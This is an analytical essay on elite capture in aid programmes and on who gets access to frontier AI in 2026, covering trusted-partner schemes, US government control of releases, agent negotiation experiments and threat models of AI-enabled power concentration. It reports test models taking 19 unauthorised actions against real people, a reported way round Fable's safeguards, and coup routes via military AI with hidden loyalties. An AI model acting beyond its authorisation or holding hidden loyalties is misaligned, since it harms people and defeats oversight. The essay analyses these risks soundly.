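Rules that stop officials from favouring some areas may lead them to abuse their power in other ways. In a Kenyan experiment that Mookherjee reviews, researchers asked elected councillors to divide water projects among the wards of their county, and the councillors favoured their own. When the researchers required equal treatment, this bias shrank considerably. But the councillors then wanted more control over how each project was managed, possibly because they could collect bribes from the people using the water. Similarly, a simulation for the Brazilian state of Roraima predicted that limiting legislators to one term would divide money more fairly among towns but leave people worse off overall, because legislators who could not be re-elected would steal more.

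Higher officials also favour some places over others when they have a choice. In three South Indian states between 2008 and 2019, state politicians decided which areas were eligible for drought relief. A third of the areas that had a drought got no relief, and a third of the declarations went to areas without a drought. Electoral competition helped explain which areas were declared eligible. The errors may not all be political, but these politicians had less excuse for them than a village chief who misjudges a neighbour's income, because rainfall is easy to measure.

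Kenya's presidents also favoured their own ethnic groups when allocating roads in periods of autocracy, but this favouritism disappeared under democracy. So centralising a programme is riskier where voters, courts or rival parties can't restrain the people in charge.

### Who gains when local elites lose control

Bypassing local officials strengthens the central government even if it never cheats, because voters can see who is paying them. Since 2014, India's ruling party has tried to reduce funding for programmes run by state and local governments. These include the job guarantee, which seemed to win votes for rival parties in the states they governed. The ruling party has also introduced benefits that people associate with the central government, and these raised the party's share of the vote. Mookherjee expects formula-based programmes to shift power from regional governments to the centre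 in much the same way. A minister who can't choose which households benefit under a formula can still choose which programmes to fund and whose name to put on them.

Reducing local discretion can also remove people's protection from central government policies. In China in the 1980s and 1990s, elected village leaders introduced more policies that local people wanted, and some enforced the one-child policy loosely. After 2000 the central government became better at monitoring these leaders and reduced their autonomy. The loose enforcement had benefited many families, though the central government may have seen it as a failure of implementation that needed fixing.

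Some critics think that worries about local elites mainly serve the people above those elites. In *Employing the Elite Capture Critique to Legitimize Top-Down Control of Development Resources*, Shapland, van Paassen and Almekinders trace these worries from Madison's campaign for a national constitution to colonial governments, which used them to justify taking wealth from farmers. They also reviewed 100 widely cited articles on elite capture and found that most concerned local elites in poorer countries, while charities and donors were missing from the debate.

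Shapland and colleagues then compare what charities keep with what villagers take. In the Congolese village programme, the charity in charge spent 57 percent of a £30 million budget on running costs and on training communities to decide fairly. The charity found that local people had misused £21,251 of the £13 million that went to villages, well under 1 percent. Researchers later gave each village $1,000 without the charity's supervision, and 15 percent of that money was unaccounted for. Shapland and colleagues take these figures to mean that the charity captured 57 percent and the local elite 15 percent.

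The comparison is unfair to the charity, because salaries and vehicles are costs of delivering aid. They count as capture only if staff use their position to take more than the work requires. Close supervision may also be why so little went missing the first time. But the missing share was about the same in villages that had been through the programme and villages that hadn't, so the expensive training had no visible effect on honesty once the supervisors left. A donor that spends more than half of its budget on preventing theft and running its own offices should at least check how much theft there would be without that spending.

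Elite capture is also a bigger problem in some places than others. Shapland and colleagues argue that in much of rural West Africa labour is scarcer than land, so a rich family can't secure its position by buying up fields. Custom also obliges anyone with a surplus to share it. In 177 Senegalese villages, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all households have the same) to 1 (one household has everything), was only 0.14 to 0.18. This fits evidence that capture is worse where landownership is unequal. Chiefs in such villages may deserve more discretion than landlords in Maharashtra.

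Direct transfers cost 2 to 4 percent to administer in Pakistan and Indonesia, so the complaint about overheads applies less to them. The complaint about power applies more, because a proxy means test gives villagers no say in who counts as poor. Pakistan's formula was fairer than its politicians had been, but the government adopted it because foreign donors insisted.

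## Who gets the most capable AI today, and who decides?

There is no published formula for deciding who gets the most capable AI systems, as there is for deciding which Pakistani households get cash. Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants, and anyone who can pay can usually get a model close to the best. In 2026, however, developers began offering some of their strongest models only to trusted partners, organisations that may use a model before, or instead of, the general public. Developers chose these partners themselves at first, but the US government then took a growing part in the choice without publishing its criteria. There is no documented case of a partner getting access through personal ties or payment, but outsiders know too little about the choices to rule it out.

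### Who uses AI assistants

Sharp and colleagues divide unequal access to AI agents into availability, quality and quantity. Availability depends on whether a company offers an agent where someone lives and whether that person can afford and use it. A shopkeeper may go without an agent sold in her country because it works badly in her language. Not everyone without an agent is excluded, since some people don't want one.

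Nearly half of US adults now use AI chatbots, mostly to look things up, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. The Pew Research Center reports in *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* that about half of Americans with a university degree had tried ChatGPT by early 2025, compared with 18 percent of those with no more than a high-school education.

Differences between countries are larger. In its September 2025 *Economic Index* report, Anthropic compared each country's share of the use of its assistant, Claude, with the country's share of the working-age population. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its population share, while India's was about a quarter of its population share. The data cover only Claude, so they may exaggerate the gap if people in poorer countries prefer other assistants.

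Women have caught up with men in using ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) classified its users by first name in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Typically female names made up about a fifth of the total in the months after its launch in late 2022, and just over half by June 2025. ChatGPT has also spread rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, which Sharp and colleagues attribute to an interface that requires only ordinary language.

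The surveys and company data from 2025 are already old for such a fast-changing technology. They also count every user equally, whether that person asks a free chatbot for a recipe or directs a team of agents.

### What better and more numerous agents cost

ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, but OpenAI has just over 50 million paying subscribers, about one for every 18 users. Paying customers typically get stronger reasoning, faster answers or more tools.

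Sharp and colleagues expect inequality to depend most on two aspects of an agent's quality, its general intelligence and its ability to use other software. An agent that can't log in to a bank or a booking system can only give advice. Banks, cloud companies and software platforms decide which agents may connect to their systems, so they influence who benefits.

How much AI people can use depends largely on money. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists prices per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) for three new models. The table applies these prices to a hypothetical task in which an agent reads a million tokens of documents and writes 200,000.

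| Model | Price of reading | Price of writing | One agent does the task | Ten agents do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol (most capable) | $5.00 | $30 | $11.00 | $110 |
| Terra | $2.50 | $15 | $5.50 | $55 |
| Luna (cheapest) | $1.00 | $6 | $2.20 | $22 |

One task with Sol would cost more than a person in the Malawian villages spent in a month in 2012. Even ten agents would cost an American law firm less than an hour of a lawyer's time.

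Ten agents may not be ten times as useful as one. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which very similar agents increasingly duplicated each other's work, while varied groups of weaker agents sometimes did better than a single stronger one. For the price of one Sol agent, someone could run five Luna agents with different instructions. But dividing up the work and checking the results takes some skill, so this approach is more likely to help experienced users.

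### How quickly cheaper models catch up

The price of a given level of ability is falling fast. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a model as good as Sol would do the $11 task for about 85 cents a year later. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task.

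Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, are also close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap may be wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

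Raschka's comparison leaves out models that only trusted partners or the developers' own staff can use, so the gap between the public and these insiders is larger than the comparison shows. Whether a lag of a few months matters depends on the task. A farmer identifying a leaf disease loses little by using the best model from a few months ago. A small supplier whose agent bargains with a large retailer's agent may lose money if the retailer's agent is better, even if both improve every year.

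Sharp and colleagues point out that people who download a model still need computing power and engineers to use it well, which favours those with more resources. Renting access from the developer avoids these costs but leaves the customer dependent on a company that can change or withdraw the model.

### Who gains when everyone has the same assistant

An experiment in Kenya suggests that equal access to AI can widen existing differences. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners over five months. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI mentor that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer questions over WhatsApp, and gave the rest a standard business guide.

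On average, the mentor did not change how the businesses performed. But owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand gained 15 to 20 percent, depending on the version of the paper, while those who had been struggling did 8 to 10 percent worse. If the lower figures applied to profits, an owner who had been making $200 a month would now make $230, one who had been making $50 would make $46, and the gap between them would grow from $150 to $184.

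Both groups asked the mentor for advice. Otis and colleagues explored the explanation that struggling owners brought it harder problems. A shop that is losing customers may need a different location or more capital, and a chatbot can't supply either. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers did not randomise what people asked. Current models are much better than GPT-4 was, so struggling owners might do better with them, but better advice might also help the stronger owners even more.

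These results differ from those of the earlier workplace studies in which the least experienced staff gained most. Those staff mostly did well-defined tasks, such as drafting text, where an assistant can supply what a beginner lacks. Business owners have to judge which advice suits their situation, and successful owners may already be better at that.

Nobody diverted anything from the struggling Kenyan owners, so this was not elite capture. An auditor who saw only that richer owners had gained more from a public AI programme could easily mistake the unequal gains for capture. To tell the two apart, the auditor would have to check whether everyone had received the same assistant on the same terms.

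Much of the inequality in access to AI isn't elite capture. Axios compares the gap to the spread of electricity in the United States. By 1930, nearly 90 percent of urban homes had electricity but only about 10 percent of farms did, because private utilities saw little profit in wiring scattered farms. Trusted-partner programmes are a better place to look for capture because someone chooses each recipient.

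### Developers choose the first partners

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It could help attackers break into computer systems and defenders repair them. Anthropic limited access to selected companies and agencies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes what followed. OpenAI set up a similar programme for its own cybersecurity model, called Daybreak.

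The companies' partners often included their major business customers, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). This could be favouritism towards those who pay most, but a major customer may also run software that millions of people depend on, which would justify making it a partner anyway.

The government soon began to intervene in developers' decisions about access. By early May, the White House had opposed an Anthropic plan to give more organisations access to Mythos, Claims Journal (2026) reported.

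### The June order and the ban on foreign users

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave the government a formal role. It told officials to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

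Officials also had to design a voluntary arrangement that would let a developer give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would then choose those partners together. The order ruled out using this section to create a compulsory licensing system.

The order told the Department of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to get for operators of critical infrastructure "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". If large banks got the models and community banks never did, one could argue that the benefit had not reached some of its intended recipients.

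But a rural hospital that officials left out would have little recourse. The order set no number of places for small organisations and no deadline for reaching them. It also included a standard clause that it gave nobody a right enforceable against the government.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is related to Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards for general use. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off all users because it couldn't reliably check their nationality in real time.

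Anthropic said at the time that the letter had not explained the security concern in any detail. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials seemed to be worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had looked at a demonstration and found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. This account comes from a company with an obvious interest in getting its products back on sale. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards.

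The ban also affected allies. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it within days. Foreign organisations that defended computer networks lost access as well.

### OpenAI's preview and the end of the ban

The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 shortly before it was due out. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released it to a small group of trusted partners. About 20 of them got access through Amazon's cloud service, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack.

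Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were participating. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported for the Associated Press that customers needed the administration's approval. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved customers one by one. OpenAI objected to making this arrangement permanent, arguing that it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders who needed them.

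On the same day, Anthropic announced that the government would let it restore Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure. Chatham House notes that all of them were American. The government lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

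The government cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began. A delay that short matters little to most users, but it could matter much more to a security company competing with one of the chosen partners, or to a hospital with a security flaw that someone else has already found.

### Did the White House take over the choice?

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies and organisations could use the latest frontier models. That week the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for government and industry to find and fix software flaws together. One source said Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of approving access to new models, a task Trump's order had not given the clearinghouse.

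A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing was voluntary. Other outlets repeated the story, but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relied on CNBC's sources, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The denial is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when the government forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users and asked OpenAI to limit a release. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this made later requests voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that, because any company has more reason to comply with a request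 when whoever makes it can shut down its product.

There is less evidence that the White House went on to approve every partner list. That claim comes from anonymous sources describing a new arrangement, and the administration may have changed its plans since.

### A framework that few people have read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August and reviewed it with leading companies at the White House on 4 August. They decided not to publish it. Most public information about it comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

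According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers would keep a model in a high-security environment during the review, log who used it and limit access for their own employees, who are normally the first to use a new model. Axios could not establish which trusted partners would get early access, or whether foreign governments could be among them.

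Open-weight models are outside the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes two opposite predictions about the effect. Companies trying to catch up might benefit from avoiding the review, or customers might come to see reviewed models as government-approved and avoid the rest. Smaller developers worry about the second possibility, and most of them weren't at the meetings where they could have raised it.

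The administration's defenders cite national security and say the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the test itself, since an adversary could learn from it, but says "there is no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework.

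In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their argument that secrecy gives the biggest developers, who have seen the rules, an advantage over everyone else. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

Meanwhile, companies wanted to become trusted partners but didn't know how to qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Such a company can't tell whether to improve its security, describe its work differently or hire a lobbyist who knows the officials.

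Trusted-partner schemes have not stopped public releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). Under a White House accord from late September, six large companies have agreed to hire outside auditors (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

### Why restrict access at all?

The security case for unequal access depends on timing. Suppose a new model can find 100 serious flaws in a widely used browser, and the browser's developer needs a month to repair them. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have a month to exploit the flaws. Giving the developer the model a month earlier lets it repair them before attackers get the model. In this case, unequal access protects everyone who uses the browser, including people who never use the model.

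Officials had reason to worry in 2026. Nolan reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In July the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had turned off important safeguards and given the models internet access, so its tests show what the models could do without those safeguards, not what an ordinary customer could make them do.

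OpenAI's evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol was more reassuring. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still thought a phased release was sensible because tests can't cover every way people might combine a model with other tools. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

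But the security argument supports a short head start for people who repair important software much better than it supports a ban based on nationality. The ban cut off foreign defenders and Anthropic's own foreign employees, while the government's order alone would have let any American keep using Fable. Chatham House argues that limits just before release don't slow the development of more powerful models and won't fully stop the technology from spreading. Because open-weight models are six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, restrictions can give defenders some time but probably not much more.

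David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected for a different reason, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that limiting access would undermine the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. His argument is strongest against long or unpredictable delays, since a rival could gain customers in the meantime.

### Favouritism and the conditions for it

No published evidence shows that any organisation became a trusted partner because it had ties to an official or made a payment. The most alarming examples are two hypothetical ones from the Center for American Progress. In one, the administration gives early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee before an election. In the other, it holds back one company's model while approving a model from a rival that the president's family has invested in.

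The closest thing to evidence is that the government treated two developers differently. Earlier in 2026 the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, its first use of the label against a US company, and the two were fighting in court. Anthropic then received a compulsory order, while OpenAI received a request. This could be retaliation, but there was also a specific report of a way round Fable's safeguards, Fable was already on public sale, and OpenAI had been discussing its own release with officials beforehand. The government also lifted the controls within three weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a determined effort to harm Anthropic.

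The conditions for favouritism are much better documented. A small group of officials has had influence over something valuable, with no public criteria, no published list of applicants and no known way to appeal. Some of the people in charge may also benefit from their own decisions. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, and Anthropic engineers reportedly help the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House. That may be a good use of the model, but it gives the agency a reason to keep others from having it.

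The lack of documented favouritism is weak evidence that none has occurred. Economists could measure the Malawian chiefs' favouritism because they had data on both the households that got food and those that didn't. To run a similar test on trusted partners, they would need to know which organisations applied, what ties each had to officials and which were accepted, and they would need some measure of how much each could do to protect the public. Outsiders can't currently tell even how many applicants were turned down.

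## How could unequal access to AI turn into lasting power?

Getting a new model a few weeks before everyone else may seem a small privilege. But some researchers worry that advantages like this could grow until a few people control governments and economies and nobody can remove them. Their argument has five steps:

1. A few companies, governments or individuals have much better AI than everyone else.
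2. This gives them an edge in contests such as markets, lawsuits, lobbying, security and elections.
3. They use the edge to widen the gap in access.
4. Rulers and owners no longer need the workers, officials, soldiers and voters whose cooperation used to limit them.
5. The result is very hard to reverse.

Unequal access to AI could end in an extreme concentration of power. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. They call its concentration extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people, in a self-reinforcing way that nobody can meaningfully contest. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses a stricter definition in *Extreme power concentration*, requiring that a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future.

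A coup in one country wouldn't necessarily meet either definition, and a company that always gets the better of its suppliers would fall far short. Most of the evidence so far is about everyday advantages like the company's.

An argument with many steps can be weak even if each step looks plausible. If it has five steps, and each has a 60 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 8 percent. But some routes to power need fewer steps. For example, someone who controlled a country's military robots could seize its government without having to win lawsuits first.

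### Can a few actors stay far ahead?

Open-weight models lag the best models on sale by only months, which is a good reason to doubt that a few actors will keep much better AI to themselves. But developers also have models they don't sell, and 80,000 Hours thinks access to the best AI could become very limited if models become more dangerous or the market becomes less competitive.

Computing power spreads more slowly than models do. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Open models therefore do little to even out how many agents each person can run.

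However, these three companies rent their computers to almost anyone who pays, and they compete for customers. Their control would lead to exclusive access only if they stopped selling or a government told them whom to serve. Such a government order is easy to imagine after the ban on foreign users in June.

Governments might also restrict the best AI to a few groups for safety. 80,000 Hours accepts that a single developer would have less reason to cut corners on safety to beat rivals, and that fewer people could misuse dangerous models. But a race to become that developer might be more reckless than today's competition.

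### What edge do better agents give?

Sharp and colleagues argue that AI agents differ from earlier technology in two ways, the first being that one user can delegate work to many agents at once. This is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool. A tenant with a chatbot can write a good letter about a broken boiler, but a landlord with a thousand agents could dispute every tenant complaint on the same afternoon.

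The other difference is that agents compete directly with each other. If two people have their agents haggle over a car, the person with the weaker agent may lose money, however well they would have haggled themselves.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees, with no human involvement during the negotiations. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best at the time. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each advantage was roughly 12 or 13 percent of the average sale price of about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

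The employees with the weaker agent didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. People might check more carefully if they were selling a house rather than trading ping-pong balls with colleagues. But if they can't tell that their agent is losing them money, they have no reason to complain or switch.

Other evidence suggests that buying the most capable agent doesn't reliably lead to a better deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen model got better deals as both buyers and sellers. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba across 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Capability helped within a company's own range of models, but it didn't predict which model won when models from different companies met.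 Alibaba's best model kept 27 percent of the gains when selling to other companies' models, while Google's kept 48 percent.

Among the factors the experiment varied, the level of patience that researchers assigned to each agent in its instructions explained 90 percent of the differences in how agents split the gains. Changing an agent's instructions costs nothing, so a poor user could do it as easily as a rich one. But each agent in the experiment knew how patient the other was, whereas in a real negotiation a claim to be patient might be a bluff.

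The weakest group of agents also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-range models and none for the best. So a cheap but decent agent may protect people from the worst losses, even if a better one would get them a slightly better price.

### Can AI help people who couldn't afford an expert?

AI could also reduce existing advantages. Sharp and colleagues suggest that consumers' agents could compare prices and expose deceptive offers, while public agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who find the paperwork too hard. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could substantially weaken the power of online platforms over their users. It leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing inequalities.

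Lawsuits are a good test because having a lawyer is such a large advantage. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 11.3 percent of plaintiffs represented themselves. Afterwards 16.9 percent did, and the share kept rising. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the growth came in cases that mostly require a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights complaints and consumer credit disputes. There was essentially no growth in patent or securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise.

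Neither study proves that AI caused the increase, since everyone got access to it at the same time. But Shah and Levy ran a detector on a sample of complaints and found AI-written text in 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent from early 2026.

Cohen-Sasson found that plaintiffs whose complaints looked AI-written were no more likely to win than others, and that courts dismissed 61 percent of their complaints, compared with 54 percent of the rest. AI may not have caused the higher dismissal rate, because people whose cases are too weak to interest a lawyer may be the most likely to use a chatbot.

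Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports that employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose by 49 percent in a year, according to a law firm that represents employers. An employer has to pay to defend such a suit, which may give the worker some leverage even with a poor chance of winning.

Courts also have a limited number of judges. Shah and Levy found that the number of filings, orders and other entries in the first six months of self-represented cases had more than doubled by 2025. If courts respond by making complaints harder to file, people without lawyers could be worse off than before.

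### Does money from AI buy elections?

The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested whether wealthy technology companies could choose the politicians who regulate them. Super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $250 million on behalf of the cryptocurrency and AI industries. The day after the vote, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

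Voters had strong views about AI by then. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped the Democrats, who won control of Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs were changing tactics before the vote because of opposition from both parties. Bardhan and Mookherjee's election model would predict roughly this, since campaign money in that model sways only voters who don't know what the parties would do.

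The money may have bought influence despite the losses. The swing to the Democrats may partly explain those losses, since Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans these groups backed lost. The super PACs also supported many candidates in safe seats, all of whom won, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. In Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, a lobby gains most from backing a likely winner, so a donation can change policy without changing who wins.

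Using better AI in politics is also different from political spending. Sharp and colleagues describe how a rich group could use swarms of agents to overwhelm a public consultation or write separate propaganda for each voter. 80,000 Hours imagines a lobbying campaign that studies every member of Congress separately and offers each one AI help with re-election. It adds that nobody yet knows how well such methods would work, and that people may be hard to manipulate.

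### Would an early lead grow?

Winning a few contests creates a lasting advantage only if the winners turn their gains into even better AI faster than everyone else catches up. Sharp and colleagues describe how a dominant company could do this by using its private data to build better agents, which attract more customers, who supply more data.

AI research could create a stronger feedback loop, because a developer can use its best model to help build the next one. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rival. Over the next year, its AI helps it make what used to be 15 months of progress, while the rival makes only 12, so the lead grows to nine months. But if the rival can buy access to the leader's model and copy its published methods, it might make 18 months of progress that year, and the lead would shrink to three months.

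Whether the lead grows therefore depends partly on what the leader shares. Selling its best model helps its competitors' researchers, but keeping the model private means losing customers to rivals. So far, competition has pushed developers to sell, though a developer that expected its AI to improve itself very quickly might prefer to wait. 80,000 Hours considers such runaway progress possible but says the feedback could be weak or fade, which would let others catch up.

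The rich could also widen the gap by persuading governments to cut their taxes or leave monopolies alone. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that AI will do more harm in today's United States than it would have in the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were more progressive and the government enforced competition law more vigorously. If he is right, ordinary economic policy may matter as much as anything specific to AI. Krugman also says that AI's effects could provoke a backlash against the very rich, and the midterms are some evidence of one.

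### What if rulers no longer need people?

The most worrying part of the argument is that a small group with enough capable AI might not need many other people to cooperate. 80,000 Hours points out that anyone attempting something large has had to convince many others that it is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run its business.

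Stead and Hobbs note that heads of state have always relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn against them. Company leaders similarly need their boards and executives. A leader who could carry out decisions through obedient AI systems would have much less to fear from these people.

Unequal access to AI could make coups easier. Today, plotters need many soldiers to join them or at least stand aside. 80,000 Hours describes several ways a small group could instead gain control of military AI. A government might train the systems to obey its leader personally rather than the law, someone might give them hidden loyalties, or an attacker might hack many of them at once.

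Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies have good reasons to test AI systems carefully before relying on them. Plotters might also fear that the AI would act against them. But a war or an arms race could push an army to adopt AI too quickly, and a coup might become possible before most of its forces are automated. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power because the rest of the army did not intervene.

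Most governments benefit from healthy, educated citizens because they tax what those citizens earn. But a ruler with plenty of oil money can pay his supporters without investing in schools or hospitals. Some writers fear a similar "intelligence curse", in which governments get most of their revenue from AI companies and have less reason to care about people whose work nobody needs.

Oil states treat their people very differently, however. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each was ruled by a single autocrat throughout. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in states like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt.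 Their explanation makes the comparison with AI more worrying, because a ruler with automated police and soldiers would have less reason to fear revolt.

Oil money hasn't always weakened democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, ask whether the curse exists only in particular times and places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly from natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Norway was already a stable democracy with capable officials when it found oil. Countries that already have strong institutions when wealth from AI arrives may therefore cope better with it.

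Governments in rich countries are also far from depending on AI for their revenue. In 2022, taxes on company profits supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. AI companies have grown rapidly since 2022, but their share of government revenue would have to become many times larger before governments depended on them as much as Saudi Arabia depends on oil.

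People don't need to be economically useful to have political influence. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, but politicians compete for their votes. That influence lasts only as long as officials count the votes honestly and soldiers obey the winner, so automating ministries and armies could be more dangerous to democracy than automating offices and factories.

### Could anyone undo it?

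If a regime no longer depended on people's cooperation, most of the usual ways to resist it would stop working. A strike achieves nothing if the strikers' work isn't needed, and an uprising is unlikely to defeat an automated army. Many dictatorships have changed course after the dictator died, but 80,000 Hours suggests AI systems could keep enforcing his wishes indefinitely. Foreign rivals could still challenge such a regime, unless AI had made it far stronger than all of them.

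Stead and Hobbs add that societies could come to depend on the technology itself. If a country couldn't run its hospitals or power grid without one company's AI, its government would find it hard to punish that company, even if the law and the voters supported doing so.

These predictions concern governments and armies that run almost entirely on AI, which no country has. Many people would try to prevent countries from reaching that point, including most of those who hold power today, who would lose out if one small group took control. They could use courts, journalism and elections to do it. The main doubt is whether they could act in time. 80,000 Hours worries that very fast AI progress could make elections too infrequent for voters to have much influence, and that secrecy could keep people from noticing what was happening.

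Even small advantages can become permanent. Sierra Leone's ruling families have kept the privileges they gained under colonial rule for well over a century. An early decision about who may build or use the best AI could last in the same way, because the people it favours would have the motive and the means to defend it.

### How likely do experts think this is?

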